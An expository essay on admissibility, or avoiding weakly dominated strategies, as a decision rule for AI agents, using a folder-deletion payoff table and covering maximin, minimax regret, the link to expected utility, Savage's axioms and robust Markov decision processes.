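# Avoiding dominated strategies as a cautious decision rule for AI agents

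## What it means for a strategy to be dominated

In decision theory and game theory, one strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well however things turn out, and better in at least one case. Admissibility is the rule of never using a strategy that another available strategy weakly dominates. Statisticians use the rule to discard inferior estimators and tests, game theorists use it to predict how careful players will act, and computer scientists use it to build controllers for software and machines whose surroundings they cannot fully predict.

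To follow the rule, an agent needs only a list of possible circumstances and a way to rank outcomes within each. It doesn't need probabilities or a theory about what other agents want. This makes the rule a natural candidate for AI agents, which often act without knowing the facts of their situation or exactly what their users want. It is harder to tell whether following the rule makes an agent behave more safely, and even a table of nine numbers gives some reason to doubt that it does.

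### States, acts and payoffs

A state is one full way that everything outside the agent's control might be, such as the environment's behavior or the true objective. A strategy (in machine learning, usually called a policy) is a complete plan that fixes what the agent does after every possible history. In a problem with a single decision, a strategy is just an act. The payoff u(a, s) is a number for how good the result of act a is in state s.

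Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space. The agent finds a large folder and does not know whether it is unneeded (state A), needed but backed up (state B), or the only copy of something the user needs (state C). The agent can delete the folder, ask the user first, or leave it alone.

| Act | A: unneeded | B: needed, backed up | C: only copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | 4 | −100 |
| Ask | 8 | 2 | 0 |
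| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting scores highest when it does no lasting harm. Asking gets the same result a little later and interrupts the user, so it scores 2 points less in A and B. In C the user says no, and nothing changes.

Act a weakly dominates act b if u(a, s) ≥ u(b, s) in every state s and u(a, s) > u(b, s) in at least one. Act a strictly dominates b if it does better in every state. An act is admissible, or undominated, if no available act weakly dominates it.

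Ask does better than Leave in A (8 against 0) and B (2 against 0) and ties with it in C, so Ask weakly but not strictly dominates Leave. Neither Ask nor Delete dominates the other, since Delete does better in A and B and Ask does better in C. The admissible acts are therefore Delete and Ask. Delete is admissible despite its payoff of −100 in C because no other act does as well in A or B.

The word "available" matters in that definition. If the agent had no way to ask, Leave would be admissible, since Delete does far worse than Leave in C. If the agent had a fourth act, say moving the folder to free remote storage with payoffs of 10, 4 and 0, that act would weakly dominate the other three. An act that does at least as well as every alternative in every state is a dominant strategy, and an agent lucky enough to have one can stop thinking. The original table contains none. (A lottery over several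 acts can also dominate an act that no single act dominates, though not in this table.)

The comparison also assumes that the act does not influence the state. If the agent's question prompted the user to wipe the backup drive, comparing Ask with Delete within column B would be a mistake, because choosing Ask would change the state from B to C.

Terms vary between fields, which causes some confusion. *Beyond admissibility* (Basset, Jecker and colleagues, 2018) calls a strategy "weakly dominated" if another does at least as well in every case, so two strategies with identical payoffs weakly dominate each other. The paper uses "dominance" alone for weak dominance as defined above.

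### Choosing among the acts that remain

After ruling out Leave, the agent must still decide between Delete and Ask, which is the decision the user cares about. Ruling out dominated options typically leaves a choice like this. In *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, Manski and Tetenov (2023) describe a three-step procedure that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald: list the states, drop the inadmissible options, then apply a further criterion to the rest. They write that dropping the inadmissible options is uncontroversial but that there is no consensus on how to choose among the others, although three criteria are the most common in the literature.

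An act's expected utility is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the agent's probabilities for the states. Delete scores 2 points more than Ask in both A and B, and 100 points less in C. If C has probability p, Delete's advantage in expected utility is 2(1 − p) − 100p, or 2 − 102p. This is positive exactly when p is below 1/51, a little under 2 percent, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between A and B.

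So an agent that trusts its probabilities has a clear answer. But the threshold is low, and evidence about p may be poor in a way that more evidence of the same kind cannot fix. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) analyzes the standard case of missing data. If a fraction m of outcomes goes unrecorded and nobody knows why, even an unlimited sample confines a population frequency only to an interval of width m. In the folder example, suppose the agent has logs of many earlier folders, that 1 percent of those with a recorded outcome turned out to be only copies, and that a tenth of all outcomes are missing from the logs. The true frequency of only copies is then between 0.9 and 10.9 percent. The threshold of 1/51 falls inside that range, so the logs do not settle whether to delete.

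The other two criteria don't use probabilities. Maximin selects the act whose worst payoff is highest. (Statisticians count losses instead of payoffs, so they call the same rule minimax.) The worst payoffs are −100 for Delete and 0 for both Ask and Leave, so maximin rules out Delete and ranks Ask and Leave equally, even though Leave is dominated. According to Manski and Tetenov, when any of these three criteria yields a unique choice, that choice is admissible, but a tie can include dominated options that do worse only in states that don't affect the criterion. An agent that drops dominated acts before applying maximin chooses Ask.

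The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 because he thought Wald's rule was too conservative. Minimax regret compares acts by their regret. An act's regret in a state is the best payoff available in that state minus the act's own payoff. The best payoffs here are 10 in A, 4 in B and 0 in C.

| Act | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
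| Delete | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ask | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leave | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret picks Ask by a wide margin. The rules react differently to a small change in the numbers. If the question annoys a user whose folder turns out to be the only copy, Ask scores −1 in C instead of 0. Ask then no longer dominates Leave, and all three acts are admissible. Maximin switches to Leave, which scores 8 points less than Ask in A but only 1 point more in C. Minimax regret still picks Ask, because its largest regret remains 2.

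### Three meanings of "conservative"

People use "cautious" and "conservative" to mean at least three different things, and only one of them describes admissibility.

One is the habit of wasting no chance. In reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a system from a specification of what it should do, designers traditionally look for a winning strategy, one that reaches the goal whatever the environment does. If none exists, the traditional method offers no further guidance. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) object to this in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* and list "Never Give Up" as a goal separate from correctness. They imagine a flight control system that can guarantee timely service only for up to 100 planes. It may well handle more if the planes do not all signal an emergency at once, but designing purely for the worst case gives no reason to make it try. Admissibility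 does, because it rules out dominated acts. An act such as Leave, which forgoes a possible gain and gets nothing for it in any other state, is dominated.

A second meaning is limiting the worst loss. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), a critique of how medical statistics informs treatment choices, calls maximin "intentionally ultra-conservative" in this sense. Minimax regret also fits this meaning, though less strongly, because an option with small maximum regret is close to the best available in every state.

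In writing on AI safety, "cautious" also often means changing little or deferring to someone else. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of an AI that has to make a burrito. A conservative plan is to buy ingredients and cook them rather than build nanomachines that assemble a burrito, even if the nanomachines would do it better. When an unusual step looks worthwhile, the AI flags it for the user to check. Bloem and colleagues describe an engineering counterpart, a controller for a plane or car that hands over to the human operator when the environment pushes it toward a failure it cannot rule out. The controller has to warn the operator some steps in advance and avoid calling for help unnecessarily.

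Admissibility offers neither of these last two kinds of protection. Delete can destroy the only copy of a user's work and is still admissible. Dominance depends only on which act does better in each state, not on how much better it does, so changing the payoff from −100 to −1,000,000 would leave the same two acts admissible. An expected-utility agent, however, would then delete only if the probability of C were below 1 in 500,001.

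The only act the rule eliminates from the table is the one that changes nothing, so the rule does not favor changing little. Ask, which is a form of deferring, survives because of its payoffs, not because it defers. If the user never answered messages, asking would lose 1 point in every state and achieve nothing. Leave would then strictly dominate Ask, and the rule would forbid asking.

### Whether an undominated act exists

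When there are finitely many acts, the rule never forbids all of them, so an agent can always obey it. Suppose the agent starts from any act and, whenever another act weakly dominates the current one, moves to that act. Each new act gives at least as much as the previous one in every state and more in some state, so the agent can never return to an act it has left. Because there are finitely many acts, the moves must end, and they end at an undominated act. If the starting act was dominated, this final act dominates it. In a finite problem, then, an agent that gives up a dominated act always has an undominated, or admissible, replacement that is no worse in any state and better in some.

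Both conclusions can fail when there are infinitely many acts. If an agent receives a prize of n for naming the whole number n, naming n + 1 is always better than naming n, so no choice is admissible. The same problem arises with bounded prizes, such as 1 − 1/n, which increases with n but never reaches 1.

In a well-known two-player version, each player names a whole number, and the larger number wins. For every n, naming n + 1 wins wherever naming n would, and also wins against n, so it weakly dominates n. The game is also a counterexample to the minimax theorem, the result that the most one player can guarantee equals the least the other can hold that player to. Holzman (2024) proves in *The Minimax Property in Infinite Two-Person Win-Lose Games* that the theorem holds for a win-lose game and all its subgames exactly when none of those subgames has the structure of the larger number game.

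Manski and Tetenov note that the admissible set could in principle be empty, but that applications usually have enough regularity to prevent it. Typical conditions are that the set of acts is bounded and includes its own limit points, and that payoffs vary continuously, so that a series of ever better acts has a best one. These conditions ensure only that some acts survive a single round of removing dominated ones. *All Games Have Equilibria in Finitely Additive Strategies* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2025) gives a two-player game with continuous payoffs, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 1, where repeatedly removing dominated strategies leaves none.

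### From Wald's statistics to games on graphs

The theory began as a way of unifying statistics. According to *Abraham Wald* (Schneeweiss, 2005), a 1939 paper by Wald already contained the main ideas, though not always under their current names. These included admissibility, the minimax solution and the Bayes solution, which minimizes average loss under given probabilities. Wald treated estimating a quantity and testing a hypothesis as two cases of one problem, choosing a rule that turns data into a decision. One rule is better than another if its average loss is no higher in any state and lower in some state. Wald also defined a complete class as a set of rules that contains a better rule for every rule outside it, so a statistician can search only within the set without losing anything.

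Game theory developed alongside statistical decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) proved new theorems about two-person zero-sum games and used them to show that minimax solutions exist under weak conditions. He published a book of the same title in 1950. In the statistical problem, the statistician plays against Nature, whose possible strategies are the states. In games between people, the opponents' strategies replace the states, and the definition of admissibility stays the same. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), who studied when players will repeatedly remove dominated strategies, call admissibility a "prima facie reasonable criterion".

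Games on graphs connected the idea of dominance to machines. In these games, two or more players move along the edges of a finite graph forever, and whoever controls the current vertex chooses the next one. One player can represent a program and another its environment, and the infinite path they trace is a run of the program. Although the graph is finite, a strategy may depend on the entire history of play, so there are infinitely many strategies and the simple argument that an undominated strategy exists does not apply.

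Berwanger studied this question in 2007 for games in which each player either wins or loses. *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games* (2016) reports that, as in the finite case, admissible strategies always exist and every dominated strategy is dominated by an admissible one. It also reports that the admissible strategies on a finite graph form a regular set, meaning roughly that a machine with finite memory can recognize them, and this result made it possible to develop algorithms.

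At about the same time, Faella (2008) asked in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States* what a program should do from a position where it cannot force a win. The classical theory treats all strategies as equally good there. Faella pointed out that the environment is often not really hostile, and that the model may give it more moves than it has in reality, so a program that keeps trying may well succeed. Faella preferred admissibility, which assumes nothing about the environment's behavior, to maximizing the probability of winning against an environment assumed to move at random. Faella published the work in 2009 as *Admissible Strategies in Infinite Games over Graphs*. In synthesis, a strategy that is admissible with respect to a stated goal is now also called a "best-effort strategy", though many papers on games on graphs just use "admissible".

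Berwanger's guarantee, however, requires that players see every move. Brenguier, Pauly and colleagues (2017) show in *Admissibility in Games with Imperfect Information* that when players do not, admissible strategies are certain to exist only for goals that are closed sets, meaning that any failure becomes definite after finitely many steps. "Never enter the restricted area" is such a goal, but "eventually deliver the package" is not, because the package could always still arrive later.

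The guarantee also requires that winning and losing be the only outcomes. It can fail with just three possible payoffs, as Basset and colleagues show with their Help-me? game. A player can stop at any time and collect 1, or ask another player for help. The other player either helps, which ends the game with a payoff of 2, or declines, which returns the first player to the start. Asking forever without success gives a payoff of 0. A plan to ask k times and then take the 1 is dominated by a plan to ask k + 1 times before stopping, which is never worse and is better if the extra request brings help. Since this holds for every k, none of these plans is admissible.

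The only admissible strategy left is to ask forever. It does not dominate any of the eliminated plans, because against a partner who never helps, it earns 0 while each of them earns 1. An agent that follows the rule here has to give up a payoff it could have secured at any moment, with no guarantee of getting anything in return.

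## How avoiding dominated strategies relates to maximizing expected utility

In finite problems, avoiding dominated acts nearly coincides with maximizing expected utility, even though only the second rule requires a probability for every state. If there are finitely many acts and states, and the agent can randomize among its acts, then an act is admissible exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some full-support belief, meaning one that gives every state a probability above zero.

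Statisticians and game theorists reached this result separately. Wald showed in 1947 that in many statistical problems the Bayes rules form a complete class. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) explains that every admissible rule in such problems therefore minimizes average loss for some prior, a belief held before seeing the data. The economist David Pearce proved a version for games in 1984, which Halpern and Pass restate with the full-support condition in *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2019). *Dominance and Optimality* (Cheng and Börgers, 2023) compares the two traditions. A standard statistics text from 1967 has a theorem for each direction, but it shows only that admissible rules are best for some belief, which may assign zero probability to some possibilities. Cheng and Börgers remark that statisticians do not seem to have noticed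 that this belief can have full support.

### Why randomized acts matter

Suppose the state is either X or Y and the agent can bet on X, bet on Y or hedge.

| Act | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on X | 4 | 0 |
| Bet on Y | 0 | 4 |
| Hedge | 1 | 1 |
| Flip a fair coin between the bets | 2 | 2 |

Neither bet dominates Hedge, since each pays less than Hedge in one of the states. The coin flip does, with an average payoff of 2 in both states. (The coin needn't be fair. Any weight on Bet on X between a quarter and three quarters also works.)

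Maximizing expected utility also rules out Hedge. Betting on whichever state the agent thinks is more likely has an expected utility of at least 2, so no belief makes Hedge the best choice. If the definition of dominance left out randomized acts, Hedge would be admissible even though no belief makes it the best choice, and the theorem would be false.

As Hedge's payoff rises, it stops being dominated at the same point that it becomes best for some belief, as the theorem predicts. If Hedge paid 3 in both states, no mixture of the bets would dominate it, and it would be best for any belief that gives X a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. If it paid 2, it would equal the coin flip. It would then be undominated but best only for an agent that thinks X and Y equally likely, and even that agent would be indifferent among all three acts. Cheng and Börgers call such an act redundant. They prove that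 an act is the only best choice for some belief exactly when it is neither redundant nor weakly dominated.

Allowing mixtures, however, requires more than a ranking of outcomes within each state. To show that the coin flip beats Hedge, we must compare an even chance of 4 or 0 with a certain 1, so the payoffs must measure how the agent values gambles.

Randomizing doesn't change which acts are weakly dominated if every payoff is 0 or 1. Payoffs take this form when an agent either achieves its goal or fails. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) show in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance* that, in such problems, any act weakly dominated by a mixture is also weakly dominated by a single act. Wherever the dominated act scores 1, every act in the mixture must also score 1, or the mixture's average would be below 1. In some state where the dominated act scores 0, at least one act in the mixture scores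 1, and that act weakly dominates it on its own.

### Proving the theorem

If an act a maximizes expected utility for a full-support belief, no mixture of acts weakly dominates it. Suppose some mixture did. It would do at least as well as a in every state and better in at least one. Because the belief gives every state positive probability, the mixture would have a higher expected utility than a. But a mixture's expected utility is an average over the acts in it, so at least one of those acts would also have a higher expected utility than a, which contradicts the assumption that a maximizes expected utility.

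To prove the other direction, we assume only that an act is undominated and must find a belief under which it maximizes expected utility. A linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum under linear constraints, can find one. Conitzer and Sandholm use the following program to test whether a mixture weakly dominates act a, where wᵢ is the probability that the mixture puts on act i.

Maximize Σₛ [Σᵢ wᵢ u(i, s) − u(a, s)]

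subject to Σᵢ wᵢ u(i, s) ≥ u(a, s) for every state s, with Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 and every wᵢ ≥ 0.

The constraints require the mixture to do at least as well as a in each state, and the objective is to maximize its total gain over a across the states. If the maximum is above zero, the mixture that achieves it weakly dominates a. If a is undominated, the maximum is zero, because the agent can always put all the weight on a for a gain of zero.

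Every constraint in a linear program has a multiplier, a number that measures roughly how much the maximum would rise if the constraint were a little looser. Write yₛ ≥ 0 for the multiplier on state s. When the maximum is zero, the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that there are multipliers for which

Σₛ (1 + yₛ) [u(i, s) − u(a, s)] ≤ 0 for every act i.

The 1 in each weight comes from the total gain, which counts every state once, and the yₛ comes from that state's constraint. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. The inequality then means no act has a higher expected utility than a. Since every weight is at least 1, no state has probability zero, which completes the proof.

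In the disk-space table, no mixture of Ask and Leave reaches Delete's 10 in state A, so when the program tests Delete, only Delete itself satisfies the constraints and the maximum is zero. Multipliers of 24 on A, 24 on B and 0 on C satisfy the inequality. They give weights of 25, 25 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 25/51, 25/51 and 1/51. Under that belief Delete and Ask tie at 250/51, or about 4.9, as they must when C has the threshold probability of 1/51. For Ask, multipliers of zero are enough, which means treating the three states as equally likely. For Leave, the maximum is 10, achieved by choosing Ask alone, which gains 8 in A and 2 in B over Leave.

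Testing for dominance is fast when the strategies are already listed in a table. It can also be fast when an agent first makes an observation and a strategy must specify a response to each possible one. For these games, Conitzer and Sandholm prove that checking whether any single strategy dominates a given one is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known. But checking whether a mixture of strategies dominates it takes only one linear program.

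### What full support adds

In the disk-space table, each act is best for the following beliefs.

| Act | Beliefs for which it is best | Example with full support (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | C has probability 1/51 or less | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 |
| Ask | C has probability 1/51 or more | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Leave | C is certain | none |

An agent certain that the folder is the only copy expects 0 from both Ask and Leave, so maximizing expected utility allows either choice, but the admissibility rule forbids Leave. Giving A a probability of one in a million would break the tie, since Ask's expected utility would then be higher by eight millionths of a point. An agent can also assign a probability of zero by accident, because a computer that multiplies many small probabilities eventually gets a number too small to store and rounds it to zero.

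Some statements of the theorem omit the full-support condition. *On Experiments* (2025), for example, states that a decision rule is admissible if and only if some prior makes it Bayes. For weak dominance, this needs the full-support condition, because Leave is Bayes for the prior that is certain of C. Without that condition, the equivalence holds for strict dominance, meaning that an act is best for some belief exactly when no mixture does better in every state. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) calls this the Wald-Pearce lemma and explains it as a change in the order of two quantifiers. If for every belief some act beats a, then a single mixture beats a for every belief. In the betting example, an agent that leans toward X prefers one bet to Hedge and an agent that leans toward Y prefers the other, but both prefer the coin flip to Hedge.

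Unlike expected utility, admissibility therefore doesn't fix the belief, and it forbids probabilities of zero. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) shows that, unless an expected-utility maximizer is indifferent among all outcomes, it values an improvement in each state on its own exactly when its belief gives every state a positive probability.

According to Cheng and Börgers, game theorists have treated full support, which means giving every possibility a positive probability, as a sign of caution. But an agent can meet this condition and still be barely cautious. If it gives C a probability of one in a billion, it has ruled nothing out, but it will still delete the folder.

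Leaving the belief open is useful to anyone predicting an agent without knowing what it believes. Cheng and Börgers point out that if every undominated act is best for some belief, the strongest prediction that holds whatever the agent believes is that it won't choose a dominated act. A user who knows the payoffs in the disk-space table can count on the agent not to choose Leave, provided the agent gives every state a probability above zero.

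### What changes with infinitely many states

Both directions of the theorem weaken when there are infinitely many states. An admissible rule may no longer be best for any ordinary prior, but under standard technical conditions it is either a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules (*Bayes with No Shame*, 2026). For example, the sample average is an admissible estimate of the mean of a normal distribution under squared-error loss, yet no prior whose probabilities add up to 1 makes it best. It is the limit of the Bayes estimates as the prior spreads over a wider and wider range. Another way to recover the theorem is to enlarge the number system. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) proves that every admissible procedure in a convex set of procedures is Bayes for a prior that gives each state a positive weight, which may be smaller than any ordinary positive number.

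In the other direction, it can be impossible for a prior to give every state positive probability. At most ten states can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so only countably many states can have positive probability. If the unknown is a temperature, most exact values have probability zero, and an improvement at one of them alone doesn't change expected utility. But if average loss changes continuously with the state, an improvement at one temperature extends to a small interval around it. *Bayes with No Shame* shows that maximizing expected utility then avoids dominated strategies as long as the prior gives every such interval positive probability.

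Savage's 1954 theory of expected utility has a more surprising gap. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among acts, and his axioms remain one of the main arguments for maximizing expected utility. As *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) restates the theorem, an agent that satisfies seven axioms acts as if it maximized expected utility for a unique probability defined on every set of states. This probability is finitely additive, so the probabilities of finitely many separate events add up in the usual way, but those of infinitely many may not. The axioms also imply that any event can be split in any proportion, so a single state, which can't be split, must have probability zero.

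Wakker (1993) gives an example of the peculiar consequences of this in *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954*. The states are the fractions between 0 and 1, and the fractions in any interval together have a probability equal to the interval's length. Each fraction has probability 0, although together they have probability 1. Wakker confirms that the example satisfies all of Savage's conditions.

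Now list the fractions in some order and compare two acts. The first gives a utility of 0 in every state. The second gives 1 in the first state on the list, 1/2 in the second, and 1/n in the nth. The second act gives more than 1/100 in only 99 states, whose total probability is zero, so its expected utility is at most 1/100. The same argument with a larger number gives a smaller limit, so its expected utility must be 0. Expected utility therefore ranks the two acts equally, even though the second is better in every state.

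The example depends on the shrinking payments, because an extra 1/10 in every state would raise expected utility by 1/10. Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, shows that strict dominance holds for acts with finitely many outcomes, and that an act at least as good in every state never ranks lower. So when strict dominance fails, the two acts are always tied. Wakker presented such failures as contrary to common belief, and the belief has persisted. *On rereading Savage* (2021), for instance, describes Savage's third axiom, given the first two, as equivalent to the admissibility principle.

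*Savage Without Monotonicity*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, develops a general version. It describes how, in Savage's framework, an event of positive probability can split into countably many cells, each with probability zero. Improving an act by 1/n on the nth cell then makes it better throughout the event without raising its expected utility. An online essay on the same result, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, states the theorem more fully. If there are countably many states, no preferences satisfy both Savage's axioms and strict dominance. For larger sets of states, the proof also assumes the axiom of constructibility, from set theory.

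According to *Savage Without Monotonicity*, any one of five assumptions blocks the construction:

- countable additivity, which makes the probabilities of infinitely many separate events add up, so that cells of probability zero can't form an event of positive probability;
- an explicit dominance axiom, which rules out the tie directly;
- a restriction on acts, for example to those with finitely many outcomes;
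- a restriction on consequences that rules out ever smaller improvements;
- a restriction on states, for example to a finite number.

Most applied work already makes at least one of these assumptions, and a computer with finite memory can distinguish only finitely many states and payoffs. So the result gives no reason to expect a real AI system to be indifferent in this way. But it is a problem for anyone who cites Savage's axioms as proof that a rational agent respects dominance. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) note that Savage's theorem requires giving up countable additivity, while other derivations of expected utility require accepting it. Even countable additivity does not fully guarantee admissibility, because an improvement confined to a single state of probability zero adds nothing to expected utility.

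Finitely additive probabilities cause a similar problem when an agent uses them to randomize. In *TANSTAAFE*, Whitmeyer (2026) constructs a game in which a player gives probability zero to each strictly dominated action but probability one to the set of all of them. This can happen in the game that pays n for naming the whole number n, where every choice is dominated. A player who picks "at random from all whole numbers" gives each number probability zero but is certain to name one.

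### The argument from coherence

Many writers make the stronger claim that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must be an expected-utility maximizer. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that questions this argument, summarizes its usual form. An agent that violates the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off. A rational agent will not let this happen, so it must satisfy the axioms and therefore maximize expected utility. In AI safety, people have used this argument to predict that capable systems will come to behave as expected-utility maximizers, because training removes wasteful behavior.

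The disk-space problem can show which part of this is right. Suppose two folders come from the same project, so that both are unneeded, both are backed up, or both are only copies. The first folder has the payoffs in the table. The second is less valuable, so deleting its only copy loses 10 instead of 100. The agent must decide about both before any reply arrives, and its total payoff is the sum of the payoffs for the two folders.

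| Plan | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the first folder, ask about the second | 18 | 6 | −100 |
| Ask about the first folder, delete the second | 18 | 6 | −10 |

The second plan dominates the first, even though each choice in the first plan is admissible on its own. Deleting the valuable folder makes sense only if the probability of C is at most 1/51, and asking about the less valuable one makes sense only if it is at least 1/6, so no single belief supports both choices. An agent that applies the rule to whole plans, as the definition of a strategy requires, must make all its decisions as if it held one belief. If it checks each decision separately, it can choose a plan that does 90 points worse in C and no better otherwise.

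This is a real constraint, but it is weaker than the claim. The theorem assumes a table of numerical payoffs that already measure how the agent values gambles, so it can't show that every agent has such payoffs. It can show only that an agent with them acts as if it had probabilities. The agent doesn't need to use those probabilities. For example, an agent that follows minimax regret chooses Ask without considering how likely C is, and the theorem guarantees only that some belief would have led to the same choice.

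Without given payoffs, the argument has to rely on axioms about preferences, which assume more than that the agent avoids waste. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms include completeness, which requires the agent to rank any two options or be exactly indifferent between them, and independence, which requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when each is mixed with a third in the same proportion. *On The Independence Axiom* treats independence as the contested axiom and the one that forces the agent to weight outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

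The essay on Savage's axioms traces the dispute among writers on AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that coherence guarantees that an agent respects dominance. Rohin Shah objected in 2019 that an agent can depart from expected utility maximization without following a dominated strategy. In 2023 Thornley argued that the theorems the argument needs do not exist, and that Savage's theorem in particular does not cover dominated actions or exploitation. The tie between a better and a worse act adds to this criticism, because the agent satisfies every axiom and still fails to prefer the better act. It is less clear how much harm could follow. Wakker says that the agent would accept a trade that is certain to leave it worse off, so "book can be made" against it. The essay replies that the tie is not a money pump, because the preferences contain no cycle, and that exploiting it would depend on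 further assumptions about trade. Both can be right, because a trader could take the small payment from an indifferent agent once, but the tie alone provides no way to repeat the trade forever.

The coherence claim is harder to defend for agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent scores summaries of a document for accuracy and brevity and has no view on how to weigh one against the other. It holds a long summary that scores 9 for accuracy and 2 for brevity. Someone offers to swap it for a short one that scores 4 and 8, and then to swap that for a flawed copy of the long one that scores 8 and 2. Neither trade gives the agent something worse than what it holds at the time, but together they leave it with a worse version of the summary it started with. To avoid this dominated sequence, the agent only has to remember what it has given up and refuse anything worse. It can do that without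 deciding how much brevity is worth, so its preferences can remain incomplete.

A defender of the coherence argument can reply that the theorem applies here too, with the two scores in place of the states, so whichever undominated summary the agent ends up with maximizes some weighted sum of accuracy and brevity. But this reply relies on dominance by mixtures, which an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to reject. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) considers the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. He proves that this principle conflicts with independence and other plausible axioms when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options.

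X and Y in the betting table could stand for two objectives that the agent can't weigh against each other. The coin flip has a higher average than Hedge on both objectives, but it always ends in 4 and 0 or in 0 and 4, and neither result is better than Hedge's 1 and 1 on both objectives. An agent that accepts Lederman's principle will therefore not prefer the coin flip, and it may keep Hedge. No single act dominates Hedge, although Hedge isn't the best choice under any weighting of the two objectives. Whether such an agent "avoids dominated strategies" depends on whether mixtures like the coin flip count, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

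### What the theorem implies about an agent's goals

The payoffs are an input to the theorem, which does not restrict their values. If an agent scored +100 for destroying the only copy of something, Delete would be at least as good as every other act in every state, so choosing it would satisfy the rule.

Even the claim that an agent avoids dominated strategies is trivially true if an observer can choose the payoffs after learning the agent's strategy. For any fixed strategy, however aimless, the observer can assign a payoff of 1 to every history in which the agent follows it and 0 to every other history. That strategy then dominates any strategy that would lead to different behavior. The claim can be false only if someone sets the payoffs independently of the agent's strategy, for instance by asking what the user wants.

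An agent's behavior is also poor evidence of its goals when its beliefs are unknown. Suppose a user sees the agent delete a folder without asking. If its payoffs are those in the table, it must have thought the chance that the folder held an only copy was at most 1/51. But an agent that put the chance at 10 percent would also delete the folder if it valued losing an only copy at −18 or better. The first agent cares about the user's files and thinks the risk is small, while the second accepts a 10 percent chance of destroying something irreplaceable because it cares less about the loss.

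## Worst-case rules and the dominated policies they allow

Maximin ranks two policies equally whenever their worst payoffs are the same, even if one dominates the other, as Ask dominates Leave in the disk-space problem. A planner that maximizes only the worst-case payoff may return either one, and in practice it often returns the one it finds first.

A worst-case rule can select a dominated policy only when policies tie for the highest worst payoff. Suppose no policy has a higher worst payoff than M, and policy D dominates M. D does at least as well as M in every state, so its worst payoff is at least as high, and D is also a worst-case optimum. In a finite problem, any dominated optimum is dominated by some undominated policy, and the planner can switch to that policy without lowering the worst payoff. At least one worst-case optimum is therefore undominated.

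The same reasoning applies to minimax regret. A policy's regret in a state is the best payoff available there minus the policy's own payoff, so a policy that dominates another has no more regret than the other in any state.

### Planning when the probabilities are uncertain

The usual model for an agent that acts over many steps is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in one of finitely many positions (textbooks call them states, but that could be confused with the states of a decision table). It takes an action, collects a reward and moves to its next position, with probabilities that depend only on the current position and the action. A policy assigns to each position an action or a lottery over actions. Its return is the expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

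A planner usually estimates transition probabilities from data, and small errors in the estimates can change which policy is best. A robust Markov decision process therefore contains a set of possible transition functions, called the uncertainty set. Each transition function corresponds to a state in a decision table. The standard aim is to find an optimal robust policy, one whose lowest return over the set is as high as possible.

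Finding a policy with the best worst case is NP-hard in general, so most work assumes that the probabilities in one position put no restriction on those in another, a condition called rectangularity. This makes it possible to use robust value iteration, which guesses each position's value, then repeatedly replaces it with the best worst-case sum of immediate reward and discounted future value until the values converge.

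Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) argue in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this is often too conservative. The wind around a drone, for instance, does not depend on the drone's control policy. Their smallest example has two positions. The first gives no reward. From there, action a₁ moves the agent to the second position with probability x, and action a₂ does so with probability 2x. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. The second position gives a reward of 1 per step, and after each step the agent has an even chance of returning to the first. The planner knows only that x lies between 0 and 0.5.

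Let q be the probability that a policy moves the agent forward in one step, so q is x for a policy that always uses a₁, 2x for one that always uses a₂, and something in between for a mixture. With γ = 0.9, the values of the two positions satisfy

V₁ = 0.9 [q V₂ + (1 − q) V₁]

V₂ = 1 + 0.9 [0.5 V₁ + 0.5 V₂]

Solving these gives V₁ = 180q / (11 + 18q), which is the return of an agent that starts in the first position.

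| Policy | x = 0 | x = 0.1 | x = 0.25 | x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₁ | 0 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Flip a fair coin each time | 0 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Always a₂ | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.2 |

At x = 0 nothing the agent does makes any difference. Every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so every policy is optimal by the robust standard, including the ones that throw away more than a quarter of the available return at x = 0.5. But the return rises with q, so for any x above 0 the policy "always a₂" beats all the others. It dominates every policy that gives a₁ any probability. (The caption of the paper's figure names the opposite policy as the undominated one, but the derivation in the text leaves no doubt.)

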